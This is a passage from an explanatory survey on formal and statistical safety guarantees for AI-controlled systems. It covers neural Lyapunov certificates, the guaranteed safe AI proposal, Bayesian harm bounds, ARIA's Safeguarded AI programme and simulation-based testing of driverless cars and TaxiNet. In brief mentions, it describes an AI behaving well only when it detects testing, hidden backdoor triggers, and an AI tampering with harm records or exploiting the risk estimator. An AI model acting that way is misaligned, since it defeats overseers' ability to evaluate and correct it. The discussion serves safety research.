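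For a two-dimensional model of two linked power generators, the certified part covered 82.5 per cent of the true region, compared with 18.5 per cent for a standard polynomial method. On a laptop, training took about 8 minutes and checking took 56. For an oscillator with mild nonlinearity, the two methods were almost equal, at 95.6 and 94.2 per cent. On a ten-dimensional example, a simple quadratic function did better than the network. In *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024) also found that quadratic functions can do surprisingly well, so training a network is not always worth the extra effort.

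None of the Waterloo examples in the 2023 paper has a neural controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, train the controller and its Lyapunov function together and check them with an extended version of α,β-CROWN. On two-dimensional systems the check took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal needed between two minutes and eleven hours. They also found that the controllers from two earlier methods did not hold the machine still at the target, so the claimed guarantee of convergence was unsound.

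The following results show how computing time grows. The times for Yarbrough and colleagues include training the certificate, while the others cover only checking.

| System | Dimension | Neural controller | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 2 | Yes | Stable in the whole chosen domain | 11 seconds |
| Robot arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | Yes | Stable in the whole chosen domain | 53 minutes |
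| Pole balanced on a cart (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Yes | Settles close to the target | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Yes | Never leaves a certain set of states | 58 hours |
| Epidemic in a network (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | No | Stable in the whole chosen domain | 77 seconds |
| Quadrotor in space (Li and colleagues) | 12 | Yes | No proof | – |
| Ten linked oscillators (Liu and colleagues) | 20 | No | Settles at the target, proved piece by piece | 13 hours |

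Li and colleagues simulated more than a million flights of the twelve-dimensional quadrotor, and all converged. But long searches often found states where the Lyapunov conditions failed. The certificate therefore does not prove that the controller is stable from every state in the region, though it may well be.

### Dimension, dynamics and sensors

Dimension is the first limit, but the table shows that it is not the only source of difficulty. The ten-dimensional epidemic took far less time than the four-dimensional arm. The epidemic's equations multiply at most two quantities together, while the arm's include sines, cosines and a four-layer neural controller. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The Waterloo group reached 20 dimensions only because its system consisted of ten weakly linked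 oscillators, which the group could treat separately. Ten cars at a junction have 40 dimensions, since each has two coordinates, a heading and a speed, and cars that are about to collide are not weakly linked.

The second limit is that someone must know the equations of motion. Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that shielding and neural certificates need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. He thinks these assumptions fail in open-ended settings, where people need guarantees most.

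For vehicles the objection is weaker, because mechanics is well understood and a proof can use cautious bounds instead of exact values. The braking theorem holds for every braking rate b. On ice, with b = 2 m/s², the car needs 104 metres of clear road ahead before it may accelerate, instead of 27.5. But the car has to detect the ice for the monitor to use the right value of b.

Researchers can also learn the equations or the controller from measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for an iron ball that a magnet holds in the air, a system with three state variables. In a numerical test, dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions. One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe replaces the physics of a quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it. Verifiers can handle the network more easily, but their proofs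 apply to the real aircraft only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the aircraft's physics.

The third limit is that the controller and the monitor need accurate measurements of the state. Small errors are manageable if they have a known bound. If the measured distance may be wrong by half a metre and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the monitor can use the worst case for both and require 29.3 metres instead of 27.5. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of their theorems that allow bounded errors in the sensors and in the robot's response to commands.

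A camera breaks this condition. A vision network that misses a pedestrian outputs an empty road, rather than a distance that is half a metre off, and the monitor, working correctly on that input, lets the car accelerate. No margin compensates for such an error, and no proof can rule it out while "pedestrian" lacks a formal definition. Radar and laser scanners fit the condition better because they measure the distance to the nearest surface without having to recognise it. There is therefore good reason to give a monitor its own sensors if it is meant to protect against a vision network's mistakes.

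## Guaranteed safe AI: proof relative to a model of the world

An engineer needs two equations of motion and a limit on how fast the obstacle can move to prove that a car brakes in time. An AI that runs a power grid or advises doctors affects much more than one car's position, and nobody has equations for all of it. In May 2024, 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed guaranteed safe AI as a way to give such systems the same kind of guarantee.

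### Why the proposal asks for more than testing

Before releasing an AI model, developers usually pay people to look for harmful behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that such testing cannot give enough confidence in highly capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a hidden behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

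Test results are also reliable only if the system later meets conditions like those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and then the figure no longer applies. A capable AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Widespread use of powerful AI would also create situations that no tester has seen.

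Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade fail now that engineers have a better theory of structures. The comparison suggests that better theory improves safety, although materials and inspection have also improved. They still want developers to test their systems, and recommend funding cheap tests alongside the more ambitious work.

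### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal combines a world model, which describes the effects of the AI's actions, with a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows how likely the AI is to satisfy the specification if the world model is accurate.

Proofs about a program's output often need no world model, because the specification only relates outputs to inputs. The claim "this drug will not harm the patient" is about what happens after the output, so proving it requires a description of the patient. The description can be coarse, as long as it covers every effect that matters to the specification.

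In the formal definition, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the right probabilities may be unknown. For example, the model can list everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe whichever the person does. The specification assigns each pair of AI policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

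The AI must be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more, as it would with an open-ended goal such as "make as much money as possible". Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like the public to decide which risks are acceptable. A written specification makes that easier, because outsiders can read it and object.

As with checked proofs, the AI can remain opaque. One could instead try to make its policy understandable and prove that the policy is safe, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world model to be simpler than the policy in many domains. For example, a program that plays chess well is far more complicated than the rules of chess, which fit on a page.

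"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives examples that vary widely in how hard they are to specify formally. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification is that both programs do the same thing, which can be stated formally in a proof assistant. For a medical agent, it is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, a goal in ordinary English that is not yet a formal specification.

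### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard set of tests |
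| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics | Logical formulas with some terms defined by neural networks | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
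| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a bound on what is still uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A formal proof that failure is impossible counts as level 9, with a bound of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for such proofs, because people can trust a small proof checker without reading the proof.

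They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but they do not work out what each combination of levels would guarantee. One weak component is enough to make the whole guarantee weak. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model gives a theorem about a simulator that nobody understands, and the theorem may have little bearing on the real world. With a level 2 specification, the same verifier bounds the probability that an opaque AI would object to the outcome. An excellent world model with a level 2 verifier gives test results but no bound.

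Developers can also mix levels within one system, using strict models for the sensors and looser ones for the people who deal with it.

### One decision

Suppose an AI schedules a small region's power stations. Each evening it proposes which stations to run the next day, and a verifier checks the plan. In the world model, demand does not exceed 2,000 megawatts, each station delivers 100 megawatts, and each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during the day, independently of the others. The specification limits the probability of a shortage to 1 in 10,000 per day.

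The AI first proposes a cheap plan with 21 stations. If one fails, the other 20 still meet the demand, so a shortage requires at least two failures. There are 210 pairs of stations, and the probability that both stations in a given pair fail is at most one in a million. The probability of a shortage is therefore at most 210 in a million, or about 1 in 4,800. This bound is above the limit, so the verifier rejects the plan. Unless the AI finds a better one, the grid uses a safe default that engineers have verified in advance, such as running all 30 stations at a higher cost.

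The AI then proposes 22 stations, of which three would now have to fail. There are 1,540 groups of three, each with a probability of at most one in a billion of failing together. The probability that any group fails is therefore at most about 1.5 in a million, so the plan can run.

The result still depends on the world model. A storm that damages several stations at once would make the assumption of independent failures false. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

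(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000 per hour, this gives 0.999²⁴, or about 97.6 per cent for the day. The remaining 2.4 per cent is more than 200 times the permitted risk, and running a 23rd station would not reduce it. To meet the limit, ε would have to be about 4 in a million per hour, and someone would have to justify that figure with evidence about weather and machinery.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend checking the world model's predictions during operation and switching to a backup if the predictions fail. They also suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop.

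### When several world models fit the data

Several world models often fit the data but differ on whether an action is safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of models in which one unknown model is correct. Averaging the models' estimates of harm could understate the danger, because low estimates from the others may outweigh the correct one. The highest estimate is always safe to use, because it can't be lower than the correct model's. But some models may be very implausible given the data, and using the highest estimate from the whole set would block almost every action.

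Their solution is to listen only to the plausible members. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as data arrive. The result is the theory's posterior probability. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The number α sets how plausible a theory has to be. If S is the set of theories that remain, the bound is

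P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over theories i in S of P(harm | theory i)

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at all times, provided α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

The proof relies on the true theory generating the data, which makes its posterior unlikely to fall far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never drops below δ times the theory's prior. In that case, it stays above α, which keeps the true theory in S, so the highest estimate in S is at least as high as the true one.

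For example, suppose four theories started with a prior of 25 per cent each and now stand as follows:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by posterior, is 3.5 per cent, so a system that uses this average would allow the action under a 5 per cent limit. With α = 0.05, theory C stays in S, because 8 per cent is more than 0.05 × 98 per cent, and theory D drops out. The bound is then 20 per cent, so a system that uses the bound would refuse the action.

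With these priors, however, δ must be above 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the bound holds with slightly less than 80 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.0025. Theory D then stays in S, and the bound rises to 90 per cent. The problem grows with the number of theories. With a million equally likely theories, 99 per cent confidence requires α to be below one in a hundred million, and S will contain almost every theory that the data have not ruled out.

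The theorem makes three assumptions that would be hard to meet in practice. One of the theories must be exactly right and have a prior above zero. The system must also compute the posteriors correctly. This takes far too much computation for realistic sets of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks. Finally, every theory must give a probability of harm, so the system needs some source of information about what counts as harm.

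Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data sampled independently from one fixed distribution. It uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The bound holds after enough observations, but the theorem does not give the number required. An AI's own actions also change what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent.

They tested the bounds in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions and receives a reward, but a reward above a threshold sets off a bomb and ends the game. This imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety. The agent does not know which of 1,024 possible rules determines the rewards. Over 10,000 games, a small α led to few explosions, but the system rejected nearly every action and the agent earned little. An α close to 1 rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent.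 Values in between did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. So even in a game for which a computer can list every theory, the guarantee either greatly reduced the agent's reward or gave little benefit.

The experiment also shows why a limit on the risk of each decision can mislead. If every action carries a 10 per cent risk, which may sound tolerable, the probability of an explosion within 25 actions is 93 per cent.

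An AI may also tamper with the records of harm. A variable might show whether harm occurred, or it might show whether someone *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, these two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Averaging would not solve this, but the cautious method may. If α is small enough, both theories probably stay in S, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the system can refuse the first attempt at it. The system would still need protection against an AI that looks for mistakes in the neural network that estimates the risk, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

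### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made the largest attempt to put the proposal into practice, committing £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, had published the plan as *Safeguarded AI* in February 2024 (Dalrymple, 2024). The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that uses scientific world models and mathematical proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits. According to ARIA (2024), possible uses included balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials. The agency wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

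The work had three parts. Mathematicians and computer scientists would develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, and other teams would apply the gatekeeper in industry. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

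In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme, shortly before the deadline for applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the programme was meant to fund, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. Later events support this judgement. The 2024 proposal had suggested training a specialised AI on mathematics and computer science alone to write the proofs, but in 2026 general coding agents were writing millions of lines of proof.

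ARIA then also dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems such as energy networks. The original idea was to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with much less risk than through a general chatbot. That idea assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that progress in AI had proved this assumption false.

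Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*). Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. It has moved the £18 million into an open-source toolkit for many AI agents to build models and proofs together. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects errors to concentrate in specifications and assumptions. Part of the toolkit is therefore meant to help people examine these, for instance by showing them unexpected cases that a specification allows.

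The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these connections once used dedicated wires and now run over the internet. A good precedent is HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components including seL4 withstood long attacks by expert testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. In 2026 ARIA invited one group of teams to build and verify critical components and another to attack them.

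ARIA's published reasons for the change were its revised expectations about AI progress and about what companies and governments would agree to. None was a technical failure of the gatekeeper, so the decision does not show that a gatekeeper for a power grid is impossible, though the programme has not shown that one can be built. In June 2026 the programme's page still described demonstrations in critical domains as a future goal. The most developed example it presented was a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices.

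Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it would test only part of the 2024 proposal. The world model for a firewall describes processors, network messages and an attacker's capabilities, but does not have to predict the weather, a patient's illness or the behaviour of a crowd.

### Learning a world model that a verifier can use

If nobody can write the world model by hand, a computer has to learn it from data. AI agents already use such learned models to plan. But *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) points out that researchers judge them by how well they predict or how much reward an agent earns with them, while a guarantee needs a bound on the error. Engineers have long had such bounds for *reduced-order models*, which are simplified versions of detailed physical simulations. In some cases they can put a model's prediction back into the original equations and calculate from the mismatch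 how wrong the prediction may be. They can't do this for a model learned from video, because it has no original equations.

Statistical methods can partly fill this gap. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to choose a margin that will cover, say, 95 per cent of future cases. This guarantee holds if future cases resemble past ones, so *Reduced-Order Models* warns that it is weakest when an agent does something new. This seriously limits its use for safety, since a planner may well propose actions that nobody has tried. Another common method is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but this gives no guarantee because they can all make the same mistake.

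A different approach limits how far the agent departs from familiar behaviour. In *safe policy improvement*, the system considers all world models that fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one under all of them. The existing methods work mainly for small problems. Delgrange, Raphaël Avalos and Willem Röpke extended the theory to neural networks in *Deep SPI* (2025). They prove that performance does not get worse if each update stays close enough to the current policy and the learned model is accurate enough. On Atari games, their algorithm often did better than PPO, a standard method without this guarantee. However, the theorem is about average reward, so an agent can improve its average and still cause an occasional disaster unless the reward penalises disasters heavily enough.

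Delgrange has also outlined how agents might learn models that a verifier can analyse directly. In his example, a robot delivering packages in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked. A language model then writes a new description of the warehouse as a short program in PRISM, a language for modelling systems that involve chance. A model checker calculates the probability of a collision and reports any problems, and the language model revises the program. The robot tries part of the plan, collects more data and repeats the process.

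This is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange notes that errors could build up as the language model keeps rewriting the program and its specification. He also describes a case that the model checker alone would miss. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used, and its model predicts that the route is safe because its data don't include the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. The verifier therefore needs information about where the model has been tested, as well as the model's predictions.

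## Simulating the real world and bounding the failure rate

Developers of driverless cars can run a car's software millions of times in simulated city streets and count how often it fails, even though nobody has a model of a city street that a verifier can analyse in full. A simulator is also a world model, but it only has to run, so it can be far too complicated to use in a proof.

The result is a *statistical guarantee*, a bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a regulator who might require, with confidence z, that automatic emergency braking never lets the car get closer than x metres to the one in front in at least y per cent of cases. This is weaker than a proof, because it tolerates some failures and the bound may be wrong. Vin and colleagues consider it a reasonable compromise, since full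 verification of machines with learned components has proved intractable. Testing everything on real roads instead would be costly, impractical and dangerous, as Ničković (2026) points out in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*.

### Scenic and VerifAI

A failure rate always refers to some mix of situations, so the developer first has to say which situations the simulator should produce and how often. Scenic is a programming language for this purpose. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the people and vehicles in them. A very simple one might read:

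```
ego = new Car
walker = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(10, 40)
require ego can see walker
```

Each time the program runs, it places the tested car somewhere on the map and a pedestrian 10 to 40 metres in front of it. The last line discards scenes in which something hides the pedestrian from the car. *Scenic* (2020) reports that about 20 lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic. Language models can also write such programs, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well models of different sizes do it.

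*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduces a toolkit that takes a scenario of this kind and looks for runs that violate a specification. The toolkit picks values for the variable parts of the scene, runs the simulator, and scores each run by how close it came to a violation. If the specification is that the car always stays more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5, so a negative score means a violation. Because near misses score lower than safer runs, a search algorithm can move towards dangerous conditions before it has found a failure.

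*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a hand-written controller steers towards the centreline. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to the side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, and the Scenic program also varied the time of day, clouds and rain. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

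In more than 4,000 random runs in a flight simulator, TaxiNet met the specification only 55.2 per cent of the time. In 9.1 per cent of the runs the aircraft left the runway. The recorded conditions showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and where an intersecting runway obscured the markings. It also failed on clear afternoons, despite the good light. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the camera's view after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

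They then reran the failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. The controller succeeded every time, so the network had caused all these failures. They retrained it on the same number of images, drawn evenly from the whole range of conditions. With the new version, the aircraft met the specification in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 per cent, but it still failed where the runways crossed.

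These are failures that a pilot would recognise. A proof of local robustness around a morning photograph would not have covered them.

### From a count to a bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives the accuracy of an observed rate. If n trials are independent, the probability that the observed rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2nε²)

To get an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, we set this bound equal to 0.05 with ε = 0.01 and solve for n, which gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 trials. With the 4,000 TaxiNet runs, the error is at most about 2.1 percentage points at the same confidence level, so the true success rate was very probably between 53 and 57.4 per cent.

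That range applies to the distribution in the Scenic program, in which every starting position up to 8 metres from the centreline was equally likely. If aircraft nearly always start close to the centreline, TaxiNet's success rate in practice could be much higher. To get a figure for real operation, a developer has to find out how often each condition occurs there.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials than necessary when failures are rare, because it has to hold for every possible failure rate. Estimating the failure rate to within one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion trials. A developer who sees no failures can use a simpler argument. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n independent trials without a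 failure, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. Three thousand trials without a failure give a bound of about 1 in 1,000, and three million give about 1 in a million.

The count has to start again whenever the software changes. Otherwise a developer could fix each failure as it appears and eventually report a series without failures that provides little evidence about the final version. Even if the count restarts each time, a version whose failure rate is just above the bound has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so someone who tests 20 such versions should expect about one to pass by luck.

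Proof can reduce the number of trials. In the emergency-braking system that Vin and colleagues describe, a radar, a laser sensor and a camera each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the system uses the middle value. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser estimates are accurate, so the middle value must be accurate too, whatever the camera's estimate. Its accuracy under those conditions needs no testing as long as the guarantees are true.

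Suppose these conditions cover 90 per cent of driving and the rest of the braking system is also proved correct for them. If the developer runs 3,000 trials in the other 10 per cent and sees no failures, the failure rate there is at most 1 in 1,000, and the overall rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The same 3,000 trials spread over all conditions would give an overall bound ten times higher. Vin and colleagues also obtained stronger guarantees with this approach in their own two case studies, one on braking and one on a drone, than they did by testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.

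### Hundreds of millions of miles

Trials on public roads come from the right distribution by definition, but they are slow. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how many miles it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, and the cars would have to drive all of them without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

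One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A lower death rate would take even longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety from fatal crashes by test-driving alone before releasing the cars. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

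Google's project later became Waymo. By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance in the RAND calculation. But the cars drove most of those miles after release, as a taxi service, so the figure doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on them.

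The evidence is much stronger for less rare events. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Its published totals imply about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes over that distance, the true rate is below 0.03 per million miles with 95 per cent confidence, still far below the human rate.

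These are Waymo's own figures, although the company takes the crashes from reports that US regulators require and publishes the data for others to check. Its comparison adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, and it leaves out motorways. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures are therefore good evidence of how the cars perform on those roads, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in snow or on country lanes.

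RAND's arithmetic also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, a condition Lorenzo Strigini stresses in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's figures combine many software releases, which is reasonable for judging the service's record. But the latest release has driven only a small part of the total distance, so a new fault could go unnoticed in the average for a long time.

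Statistics can also miss a fault because of what they count. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine in November 2026 whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in use. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash rates would not reveal this problem.

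In one incident in Austin, a Waymo car stopped correctly. It then prompted a remote worker to check whether the school bus had active signals, and the worker wrongly answered no (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). A simulation of the driving software alone would miss this failure because the mistake came from the remote worker, who is also part of the system.

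### Finding rare failures faster

Most simulated trips, like most real ones, are uneventful. Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road in 1 of every 100,000 trips, and the car hits the pedestrian in one tenth of those cases. The failure rate is then 1 in a million, and a developer would have to simulate about 100 million ordinary trips to see 100 failures.

*Importance sampling* makes the dangerous situation common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If the pedestrian steps out in every simulated trip, 1,000 trips produce about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by 1/100,000, because the situation is 100,000 times rarer in reality. The estimated failure rate is 100/1,000 × 1/100,000, which is again 1 in a million, but it takes 100,000 times fewer trips.

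Practical methods have to discover which situations are dangerous. For example, cross-entropy sampling tries a range of conditions, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, samples new conditions near those, and repeats. Fremont and colleagues used it to make a Scenic program concentrate on TaxiNet's failures. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves around the tested car at critical moments. They reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

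Such factors apply only to the dangers that the method concentrates on. In the example, the simulator no longer produces trips without a pedestrian, so it cannot reveal that the car sometimes brakes for no reason on an empty road. If the developer added 1,000 ordinary trips and all of them went well, they would show only that such failures occur in at most 3 in 1,000 trips, a limit 3,000 times the rate of the pedestrian failures. The correction also depends on how often the dangerous situation really occurs. If pedestrians actually step out in 1 of every 20,000 trips, the true failure rate is five times the estimate.

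*Adaptive stress testing*, first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A learning algorithm chooses the events that the simulator would otherwise generate at random, such as gusts of wind or a pilot's slow response. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable event, because an engineer learns more from a collision caused by two ordinary mistakes than from one that needs ten freak events in a row.

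A search of this kind finds examples of failure but doesn't measure how often the system fails. Finding failures in 80 per cent of runs may only mean that the search is good at finding them. If it finds none, the search may have missed them, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply because the trials were neither independent nor drawn from the real distribution. Vin and colleagues also note that searching for counterexamples is useful but doesn't give a probabilistic guarantee. Developers need searches to improve a system, and random or correctly weighted trials to estimate how often it will fail.

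### The simulation gap

Waymo has used simulation to study fatal crashes without waiting for its cars to drive more miles. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. How far these figures hold on the road depends on the *simulation gap*, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens in the real environment.

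There is an exact bound for its effect. The *total variation distance* t between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. A failure is an event, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + t

If the simulated failure rate is 1 in a million and t is 0.01, the real rate is at most 0.010001, or about 1 in 100, and almost all of that bound comes from t.

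A simple example shows why the bound must be so pessimistic. Suppose the simulator matches reality perfectly except that it never produces fog, which occurs on 1 per cent of real trips. Then t is 0.01. If the car always fails in fog, its real failure rate is just over 1 in 100, and no number of simulated trips would reveal this. After n simulated trials without a failure, the bound on the real rate is 3/n + t. With t = 0.01, three thousand trials give a bound of 0.011, and a billion would lower it only to about 0.01.

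The distributions in this bound are over complete trips, so small errors add up from step to step, as they do in a world model used for a proof. An error of 0.0001 per tenth of a second can make t almost 0.06 for a one-minute trip.

However, a simulator with a large t may still predict collisions well if the car's software ignores the differences between simulated and real inputs. For example, a simulator that draws every tree in slightly the wrong shade never produces an image that a real camera would, so t for images is 1 and the bound is useless. It is therefore better to compare what matters for the specification, such as the distances between the car and other road users. But this comparison needs data from real trips. Showing that the simulated and real collision rates differ by less than 1 in a million requires measuring the real rate to within 1 in a million, which the simulator was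 supposed to make unnecessary.

Developers can avoid this circularity only with a further assumption about how the simulator errs. For example, an engineer might have evidence that no kind of event is more than ten times as common in reality as in the simulator. The real failure rate is then at most ten times the simulated one, which would be 1 in 100,000 in the example above. This is a much better bound, but it fails for anything the simulator leaves out, such as the fog.

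### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the gap between simulation and reality for a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. VerifAI simulated 1,294 cases, and in 2 per cent of them the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre.

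They chose seven cases and repeated them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Setting up the equipment took eight people half a day.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy because the software had failed to detect it for at least a second. In four others, Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first.

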